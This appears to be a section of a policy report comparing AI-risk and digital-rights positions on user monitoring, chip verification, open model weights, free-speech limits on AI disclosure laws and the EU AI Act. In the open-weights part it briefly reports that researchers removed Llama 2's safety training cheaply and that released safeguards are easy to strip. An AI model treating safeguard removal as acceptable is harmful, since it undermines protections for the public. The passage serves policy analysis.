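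It isn't clear that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Local police had visited the house several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A tip from OpenAI might have led to another visit or persuaded officers to keep guns out of the house. The argument for reporting this account is strong in hindsight, and OpenAI now accepts it. But the company has to apply the same rule to every account that looks similar, and outsiders don't know how many there were or what became of their owners.

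### Finding 1,200 people among 1.2 billion

When a crime is rare, even accurate software can flag far more innocent people than criminals. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in a given week one user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning serious violence. A classifier catches 90% of them, or 1,080, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1.2 million people. Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning violence. The others might be writing thrillers, asking about the news or describing a nightmare.

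No police force could use a list like that, so the company needs people to review it. Suppose the reviewers forward 90% of the real planners they see and 1% of the innocent users. A team of investigators then examines the forwarded cases with the same accuracy.

| After each stage | Planners found | Innocent users still under suspicion | Planners missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,080 | about 1.2 million | 120 |
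| Human review | 972 | about 12,000 | 228 |
| Investigation | 875 | about 120 | 325 |

If the company called the police after human review, about 12 in every 13 reports would concern innocent people. If it waited until after the investigation, seven in eight reports would be correct. But the extra stages would miss another 205 planners, and employees would read the private conversations of 1.2 million people who had done nothing wrong. At ten minutes per person, the reading would take 200,000 hours, or a full week's work for 5,000 reviewers.

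The example probably overstates the accuracy of the later stages, because it assumes that a human reviewer is no more likely to misjudge the messages that fooled the classifier than any others. In practice, messages that are ambiguous to the classifier are ambiguous to reviewers too.

OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than the thousand or so that the hypothetical system would make in a week. People planning violence may be rarer than one in a million, OpenAI's reviewers may be stricter, or the company may be missing most of the people who are planning violence. It is impossible to tell which from its published figures.

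Better classifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. In November OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that, in early tests, flagged 48% fewer images and found just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The same improvement in the example would spare more than half a million people from having an employee read their conversations, but of those still flagged, only about one in 580 would be planning violence. Images are also easier to classify because the abuse is visible, whereas a text classifier has to infer whether the writer means what they wrote.

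The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. On 30 October OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seemed to be fixating on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). Losing a chat this way would annoy a novelist, but a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can do much more harm.

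This distinction could settle part of the dispute between AI risk organisations and privacy groups. People planning a biological attack are presumably much rarer than people planning a shooting, so the proportion of false alarms would be higher still. But a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus prevents some of the harm without any employee reading the conversation or any officer hearing about it. The two sides' aims conflict when a patient attacker divides the work into harmless-looking questions and asks them over several weeks from different accounts. To notice the pattern, the company would have to keep old conversations and link them.

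### How long companies keep conversations

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and for 30 days after deletion if they don't. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. These longer periods could also apply to conversations flagged by mistake, such as a writer's work on a thriller.

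Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order exempted some business customers but covered most ordinary users, who were not parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

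Removing names protects people less in chatbot logs than in most records, because users often mention their employer, town and medical history in the text. The users had no practical way to refuse, although the publishers were not trying to identify anyone and court rules limited who could see the material.

Government agencies have also been asking OpenAI for more data, though the requests are still very few for a service with more than a billion users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account information and 146 for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the previous six months. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to about two-thirds of the account requests and more than four-fifths of the content requests.

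OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than it receives government requests for data. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though not to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that reviews such reports and passes them to the police. The number of suspects is smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image.

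### The European dispute over scanning messages

European campaigners have spent years fighting a plan to make messaging services look for the same kind of material. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities obtain orders requiring a service to scan its users' messages for known images of child abuse, new ones, and adults trying to groom children. Supporters argued that abusers would otherwise move to services where nobody could detect them.

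The fiercest argument was over end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Because those companies can't read messages on their own servers, they would have had to install software on every user's phone to examine each message before encrypting it. EDRi and its members objected that this would destroy the protection encryption gives everyone, including journalists and abused children. They also feared that governments would later use the software to search for other things.

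In November 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that would limit compulsory scanning to people or groups whom a judge had reason to suspect, and would exempt encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, did not agree on its position until November 2025, when it dropped compulsory scanning and proposed to let companies continue scanning voluntarily under what had been a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. By the end of 2025, neither institution was asking for compulsory scanning of everyone's messages, but they still had to negotiate a final law, including how far voluntary scanning should go.

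The campaigners' best argument doesn't apply to chatbots. A chatbot provider has to process a message to answer it, so it can run a classifier without weakening encryption or putting software on anyone's phone. Unlike Signal, which promises its users that it cannot read their messages, OpenAI receives what users write to ChatGPT.

Their other arguments still apply. A classifier that scans private messages for grooming makes the same kind of mistake as one that scans chats for murder plans, and a government could ask a chatbot company to look for other things as easily as it could ask a messaging company. A company can also process text without letting its staff read it, as a telephone company carries calls without listening to them. The company intrudes on privacy mostly when it does more than answer, by storing the conversation, showing it to a reviewer or sending it to the police.

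Better privacy technology could bring the encryption dispute to chatbots. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, runs AI models on servers designed so that even Apple can't read users' requests. A chatbot built this way could still refuse to help with a bomb, but no employee could read the conversation and call the police. A legislature that wanted companies to report such conversations to the police would have to ban the design or require a way around it.

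### Checking where a chip is

Similar secure hardware would help governments check where AI chips are and what they are doing. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by buying the chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also wants hardware to disable a chip in an unauthorised country.

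The simplest location check uses the speed of light. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed answer arrives within three milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres from the server. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

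A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is in the right region, unless someone has extracted its key. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip has been moved, because a busy network can also cause a delay, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it gives no answer. Inspectors would therefore use the check mainly to decide which data centres to visit.

This design has almost no effect on personal privacy. It reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but not what the chip is computing or who is using it. Most of these chips are in data centres, so their locations don't show where any individual lives or worships, whereas the phone records that government agencies buy can.

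In August 2025 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, published a statement against building backdoors and kill switches into its products. It compared them to the Clipper chip, which EPIC's founders had fought in the 1990s and whose defeat was one of the digital rights movement's earliest victories. Nvidia had commercial reasons to oppose them. A week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks, including location tracking, in a chip it wanted to sell in China.

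The comparison is fair for a kill switch, because if American officials could shut down a foreign hospital's servers by sending a command, a hacker who stole the means to send it could do the same. It is much weaker for a location check, which gives nobody a way to read the chip's data or shut it down. Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia itself had built optional software that could show customers where their chips were.

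### Checking what chips compute

A government that wanted to limit the training of very powerful models would need to know where developers keep their chips and how they use them. The crudest evidence of use is electricity consumption, which an inspector can measure without seeing any data. A training run on tens of thousands of chips uses a great deal of power for weeks. Measuring it can show that a large computation took place, but not whether the chips were training a language model or forecasting the weather.

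Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a more precise method in 2023. While a model trains, each chip would occasionally record a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but changing a single weight would change the code. The developer would later give an inspector an account of how it had trained the model. The inspector would rerun a few short stretches of the training on a trusted machine and check whether the results matched the recorded codes. If they did, it would be very unlikely that the developer had invented the account.

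To rerun even a short part of a training run, an inspector needs some of the weights and training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets and may include personal information. Shavit suggested doing this on hardware that both sides trust, inside the developer's own data centre if necessary, so that only the result of the check is shared with the inspector. The inspector would learn, for example, that the run had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but not what was in the data. Engineers have built parts of such systems, but no government has yet relied on one to enforce a limit on training.

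Critics fear that a chip that signs a random number today might later report which programs it runs, or refuse to run some of them, because the manufacturer can update its firmware (built-in software). The Chip Security Act gives some grounds for this fear, since it would also have the Commerce Department study whether chips need further security mechanisms. The danger to ordinary users would be much greater if a later law extended the checks to the graphics chips in home computers, where people can run AI models privately.

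That argument concerns future law and future updates, and a campaigner can accept a location check while demanding limits on both. Congress could forbid officials to use the system for anything except export controls. The manufacturer could publish the firmware so that outsiders could see what it reports, and could require the chip's owner to approve each update. The manufacturer could also fix the function permanently in the hardware. This would be the strongest protection against later expansion, but nobody could then repair a security flaw without replacing the chips.

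## Open model weights and free-speech limits on AI rules

Identity checks and conversation monitoring both depend on a company that controls users' access to the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and use it without that company knowing. Digital rights groups generally welcome such releases, while AI risk organisations fear them more as models become more capable. The First Amendment may protect the publication of weights, which could limit how far American legislatures can restrict it. Companies have begun to use the same amendment against disclosure laws, which many groups on both sides support.

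### What release allows and what it prevents

Ruth Alvarez, the invented pharmacist in Toledo, could download a model with 30 billion parameters. With each parameter compressed to four bits, the model takes up about 15 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. Ruth could disconnect from the internet and ask it about her cancer treatment. No company would have a log to leak, sell or hand over under subpoena, and nobody could make her upload a driving licence first.

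Open weights also help outsiders check a model. Researchers can look inside it, alter it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. With a hosted model, they can test only what the company currently offers. Open weights also help small companies, which can build a product on a downloaded model without fearing that its developer will raise the price or cut them off.

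An attacker gets the same privacy as Ruth. The developer can't see what he asks, ban his account or take the model back. If the company discovers after release that the model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, it can quickly fix its own hosted version, but every downloaded copy will still give that advice. Built-in refusals don't help much either. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

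Both sides tend to overlook the size of the model, which is important here. The largest open models need a server with several expensive chips, which Ruth would have to rent from a company that could keep records about her. Truly private use therefore mostly involves smaller models, whereas AI risk organisations mostly worry about the largest. A restriction on the largest models would not affect the one on Ruth's computer. That distinction may not last. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year.

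### Where the two arguments part

Supporters of open weights argue that people should be able to use software without anyone watching them or deciding what they may ask. If only a few companies hold the weights, those companies decide what everyone may ask, and a government can pressure them. Supporters add that outside researchers find flaws the developer missed or concealed. They conclude that the state should restrict a release only if it has good evidence that the release adds to the danger.

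Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement along these lines around the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its signatories accepted that open models carry risks but denied that secrecy and corporate control would protect the public. In March 2024 Mozilla and CDT, the Washington digital rights group, led a letter asking the US commerce secretary to base any policy on clear evidence of added risk.

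AI risk organisations think some models already give attackers substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or soon will. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and a mistaken release cannot be undone. Holly Elmore, who later ran PauseAI's American branch, organised a protest against Meta's "irreversible proliferation" in 2023. In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors proposed a policy modelled on nuclear non-proliferation that includes keeping the weights of the most capable models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

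Few people on either side dispute that released model weights can't be recalled or that their safeguards are easy to remove. They disagree about how much the models help attackers and whether defenders can adapt before attackers use that help. These are mostly empirical questions, so evidence could in principle change minds on either side. Someone who considers private computing a right would still want strong justification for restrictions, but would find it hard to defend publishing a model that reliably taught strangers to start a pandemic.

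### Marginal risk

The usual measure of the danger is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what attackers can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. For example, a chatbot's explanation of how to grow a bacterium is little evidence of added risk if a library book explains it equally well. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method in which an assessor names a specific threat, establishes what attackers and defenders can do without the model, and then looks for evidence that the model changes the outcome. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

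OpenAI used a similar comparison before it released open models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was only slightly better at biology than open models already available. OpenAI concluded that the release was safe enough. The test was sensible, but OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model.

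Judging each release by its marginal risk, measured against earlier open models, can miss how much the risk grows over many releases. In a hypothetical case, a would-be attacker with a search engine has a 1% chance of success, and each new open model raises it by half a percentage point. After ten releases the chance would be 6%, though every developer could truthfully say that its model added very little. An assessor should therefore also measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without AI.

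Marginal risk also depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months on its general capabilities index. That December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and general scores may not reflect how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

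A short gap between closed and open models supports arguments on both sides. It suggests that an open model rarely offers a capability that paying customers could not already get from a closed one. But closed models come with refusals, monitoring and, for some security work, identity checks. If an open model of equal ability appears four months later, those protections have given hospitals four months to repair their drug pumps. The length of the gap is therefore better evidence of how long the protections last than of whether release is harmless.

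One country can also achieve only so much by banning open models. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and a ban in California or Washington wouldn't stop anyone from downloading them. An American ban might still delay a particularly dangerous capability if American developers reached it first, but otherwise it would mostly change which country's models people use.

### Between full release and a ban

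A developer could offer a model through its own website for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Or it could let vetted researchers study the weights on its own machines, which would keep much of the benefit of outside inspection but would not protect Ruth's privacy. A legislature could also set a limit based on tested capabilities and let developers publish any model below it.

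Removing dangerous knowledge before training looks more promising, because it could protect the public without taking anything from Ruth. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that develops open models), the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere reported training small models without documents on dangerous biology. These models resisted attempts to teach them that biology for far longer than models given safeguards after training. They could still use dangerous information if a user pasted it into the prompt, so the method would hinder a novice more than someone who already has the relevant papers.

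The US government has so far chosen not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring them. A January 2025 export rule would have required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 and encouraged open models in its AI plan that July.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 feared that the bill would restrict open weights indirectly. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, free-market groups and others called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They argued that no developer would publish weights if it could be prosecuted or sued for what strangers did with them. They also pointed out that safety researchers rely on open models to study how AI works internally. They were writing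 about an early version of the bill, and legislators later dropped the criminal penalty and limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. The objection about lawsuits still applied after those changes, because a developer that expects to pay for a stranger's misuse has a reason to keep its weights private.

### What *Bernstein* established

If Congress required a licence to publish weights, the first challengers in court would probably cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the encryption case that EFF won in the 1990s. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules were a prior restraint, the kind of censorship American courts tolerate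 least, because officials could refuse Bernstein a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a judge.

Campaigners often cite the ruling for more than it decided. Fletcher stressed that she was not declaring all software expressive. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before that happened. The best-known statement that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000. A year later, however, a New York appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that Congress could regulate what it did when someone ran it.

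This reasoning applies less easily to weights than to Bernstein's program, which was source code that another mathematician could read. A weights file is billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted automatically, and nobody can read an idea from it as they would from an equation. But researchers do study weights with special software and publish them so that others can check results, so a developer can reasonably argue that publication is scientific communication. A court might well accept that argument and still treat a narrow limit on the most dangerous models as a rule about what the file does, as with the DVD order. A licensing system that let officials refuse whatever they disliked would be much harder to defend.

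### Are a model's answers its developer's speech?

In its joint brief in the Anthropic case, EFF made a broader claim, about a model's answers and the decisions that shape them. The brief's other signatories included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047.

In FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), the groups base the argument on Anthropic's training methods. People at Anthropic chose Claude's training data, then trained Claude to revise its answers against written principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. The company's usage policy applies the same values to customers. The groups compare these choices to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as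 expression. The groups argue that because the state can't make a company carry messages it rejects, or tell a newspaper what to print, it can't make Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards. In EFF's (2026) summary, forcing a company to rewrite its code to remove guardrails "means compelling different expression".

The comparison with an editor works best when Claude writes an essay on a political question. It is weaker for the groups' own example, in which the Pentagon has Claude pick targets, choose weapons and launch missiles without human involvement. A company that refuses to supply software for that is mostly declining to take part in an act, not to express an opinion. The groups also cite a 2010 Supreme Court case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, to show that national security doesn't lower the standard for restricting speech. They are right about the standard, but the government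 won that case, and the court let Congress ban expert advice to terrorist organisations.

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) discusses another precedent, *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create wedding websites for gay couples. Her lawyers distinguished custom websites, which express values, from ready-made ones. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers, looks more like a custom product than the ordinary chatbot does. But the designer objected to a message she would have had to write herself, and few people would read a list of military targets as a message from Anthropic.

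In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Treating it as speech would have given the company a much stronger defence.

AI risk organisations have reason to be uneasy about the theory even when they like the result. If the Pentagon compels speech when it makes Anthropic remove a refusal, a law requiring every chatbot to refuse detailed help with growing a dangerous virus would arguably compel silence. FIRE and its partners come close to saying so when they quote a law review article by Gilad Abiri, who suggests that a requirement to train models on particular constitutional principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech".

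A narrow rule on viruses could probably still survive a free-speech challenge, because preventing a pandemic is about as strong a reason as a state can have, and *Holder* shows that courts sometimes accept such reasons. A vague duty to stop a model from causing harm would be far more vulnerable. EFF might not mind, since it objected to vague wording in SB 1047 for other reasons.

### Disclosure laws in court

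Companies can also use the First Amendment against transparency laws, because a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak. The outcome depends largely on how the judge classifies the required statement. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards, two of them named after Supreme Court cases about advertising.

| Standard | When judges apply it | What the state must show |
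|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures, though judges disagree about which ones | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest, and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

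In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California disclosure requirement for social media companies. They had to report how they handled categories of content that the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had allowed this under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made companies take positions on politically explosive subjects. The judges suggested that a state could still make a company publish its existing rules.

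Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another Ninth Circuit decision that is more worrying for AI risk organisations. It concerned a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because businesses would have had to give opinions on what content might harm a child. A frontier developer that has to assess catastrophic risk is also giving an opinion about future harm, although a biological weapon is a less contested harm than an upsetting web page. Digital rights groups sided with the companies later in that dispute, supporting the trade group NetChoice against California's appeal in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Center for Democracy & Technology* (2025).

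In *X.AI v. Bonta*, the first big test for AI, Elon Musk's xAI challenged AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide "whether they will use" a model or rely on its output (quoted in Reason, 2026). xAI had also claimed that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that the remarks on bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law doesn't require any information about bias.

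California's victory was narrow. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* standard rather than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, and said it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that xAI could still win its First Amendment claim. He thought xAI had offered only generalities about trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would ruin it.

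On appeal, the law's defenders came from both fields. In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) and 28 scholars and civil society groups asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold Bernal's decision (*Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, 2026). The signatories ranged from First Amendment scholars to technology safety and child safety groups, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the privacy group S.T.O.P. summarises the coalition's argument that a training data summary is like a list of ingredients and that xAI has already published one without visible harm to its business.

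The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has roots in privacy law, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI filed jointly in a US appeals court in support of California's AI transparency law. They argued that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, illegal material, and test questions that make a model look better than it is, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A privacy campaigner would care most about the personal information, and a safety researcher about the test questions.

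Some free speech lawyers took California's side. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the Knight Institute, a First Amendment group at Columbia University, announced a brief asking judges to give governments "substantial leeway" for laws that tell the public accurate and useful facts about commercial products. Its position shows that people who take free speech seriously can support disclosure, since a company that conceals what is in its product also keeps information from people who want to hear it.

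The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Facts, opinions and tests

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgements, tie each disclosure to the product, and avoid imposing the state's view of a contested question. A developer that writes "we collected this data from public websites up to March 2025" is stating a fact, but one required to write "our model could contribute to a catastrophe" is making a prediction that many computer scientists reject. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A company could challenge a required AI warning in the same way, by citing the dispute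 over whether AI threatens humanity.

SB 53 is fairly well placed to survive such a challenge, partly because it requires so little. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, so the state mostly makes them publish their existing policies, which the judges in *X Corp.* suggested it could do. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge. Many AI risk campaigners would prefer a stricter law that told developers which dangers to discuss and how serious to consider them, but xAI could challenge that law much more easily.

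Rules that require tests and security measures raise fewer free speech problems because they regulate conduct. Checking whether a model can hack into a power station is conduct, like crash-testing a car, and so is securing the weights or keeping records for an auditor. Free speech objections are stronger when the law makes a company publish its opinion of the results, and strongest when the law dictates what the model may tell its users. Legislators can therefore reduce the constitutional risk by requiring companies to run the tests and publish the measured results.

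### What the Anthropic rulings left open

Neither Anthropic ruling settled whether a model's answers are speech. Judge Lin's August ruling rested on the company's public statements, and she rejected the argument that such statements lose protection if they have any connection to a contract negotiation, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). An executive's public criticism of the government is speech under any theory, so she did not need to decide whether Claude's refusals are too. EFF acknowledged that she had left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology "are protected speech in their own right".

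The Washington appeals court rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in September on a different reading of the facts. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. That finding about the Pentagon's motive doesn't establish whether training a model to refuse is expressive, whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech, or whether a legislature could require safeguards that the Pentagon wanted removed.

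Lin's approach would suit AI risk organisations better than EFF's theory because it protects a developer that publicly refuses to help with mass surveillance, without giving other developers a new argument against laws that require safety tests. EFF wants stronger protection because a government could otherwise change a model's answers without punishing anyone for a public statement, for instance by requiring every chatbot to give "patriotic" answers. The Ninth Circuit could decide xAI's case without choosing between the two approaches, since a company's summary of its training data is the company's own statement whether or not its chatbot's answers are.

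## European law on fundamental rights and general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more than any American law on AI, and developers in the EU have no First Amendment to use against disclosure rules. Digital rights organisations and AI risk organisations both lobbied on the Act, mostly on different chapters, and both got part of what they wanted. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, wanted to ban or restrict particular uses of AI, such as face recognition in public places. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society wanted duties for the developers of general-purpose AI models.

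### What the rights groups asked for and got

The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and regulated "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or assessing asylum claims. Later that year, 115 organisations published a joint statement asking for much more. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other groups drafted it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*. The signatories included FLI and organisations for refugees, disabled people and app drivers, although the statement did not mention general-purpose AI or catastrophic risk.

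The signatories thought the draft required too little of the organisations that use AI. They argued that a developer can test a system before selling it but can't foresee everything a police force or welfare office will do with it. They wanted every user of a high-risk system to assess its effects on people's rights before using it. They also asked for several bans that the Commission had not proposed (full text in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*). The table compares the main demands with the law as adopted in 2024.

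| Demand in 2021 | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Ban on identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies in public, live or from recordings, by anyone | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions; conditions on searching recordings |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban on police systems that predict crime | Ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from a profile or personality traits |
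| Ban on social scoring by companies as well as governments | Ban covers both |
| Ban on profiling migrants in ways that restrict asylum | No ban; many migration systems count as high-risk |
| Rights impact assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Required of public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Public register of where organisations use high-risk systems | Public bodies must register their use, but the public can't see police and migration entries |
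| Right to an explanation and a way to complain | Right to an explanation of some decisions; right to complain to a regulator |
| No exemption for the EU's large migration and police databases | Existing databases have until the end of 2030 to comply |

### Face recognition and the exceptions for the state

The EU's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder but not shoplifting. Police also need a national law that permits the scan and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can request approval up to 24 hours after starting.

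If the police record the crowd and search the footage the next day, the Act treats the search as high-risk but doesn't ban it. They could search for a shoplifter, and they wouldn't need a judge's approval for a first identification if they had facts linking the person directly to the theft. The 2021 statement called for a ban on both live and retrospective searches because its signatories considered them equally harmful. They had a good case, since stored footage lets the police find out weeks later who attended a demonstration, though the Act does forbid searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

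None of these limits applies to a system used only for national security. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska told Computer Weekly that this exemption gives governments and companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Caterina Rodelli of Access Now objected that police and migration authorities may still use the most dangerous systems, including lie detectors. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* pointed out that European companies may also export systems that the Act bans at home.

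Campaigners disagreed somewhat about how to judge the result. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the Act "a failure from a human rights perspective and a victory for industry and police", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'*. After the political deal of December 2023, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch had described big wins weakened by major loopholes, such as giving developers a say in whether their own systems count as high-risk. Her description fits the final text better, since the Act protects employees and pupils from software that claims to read their emotions but does not protect migrants when border guards test them with the same software.

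### The campaign on general-purpose AI

The Commission's method of classifying AI by its intended use left a gap, because a large language model has no single intended use. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the examples of a program that spots skin cancer and one that spots potholes, each with an obvious purpose. A general-purpose system can do both jobs and thousands more. The institute proposed draft articles that would require developers of general-purpose systems to consider foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body assess them before sale.

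FLI argued mostly from harms that had already happened. It cited a language model with an anti-Muslim bias, models that revealed personal data, and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also argued that a flaw in one model would reappear in every product other companies built on that model, and that small European firms could not see or fix the flaw.

Several digital rights groups accepted nearly all of this in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when EDRi, Access Now and six other rights groups wrote to the European Parliament with FLI and The Future Society. The letter, Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), asked legislators to divide duties according to what each party controls. The groups argued that the developer should test the model and document its data, because nobody else can, and that the organisation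 using the model should supervise it and deal with the risks of that particular use.

This agreement continued despite the quarrel over FLI's pause letter. In April 2023, two weeks after attacking the letter, Timnit Gebru helped lead a brief telling EU legislators not to exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Like FLI, she wanted legal duties for the companies that build the models.

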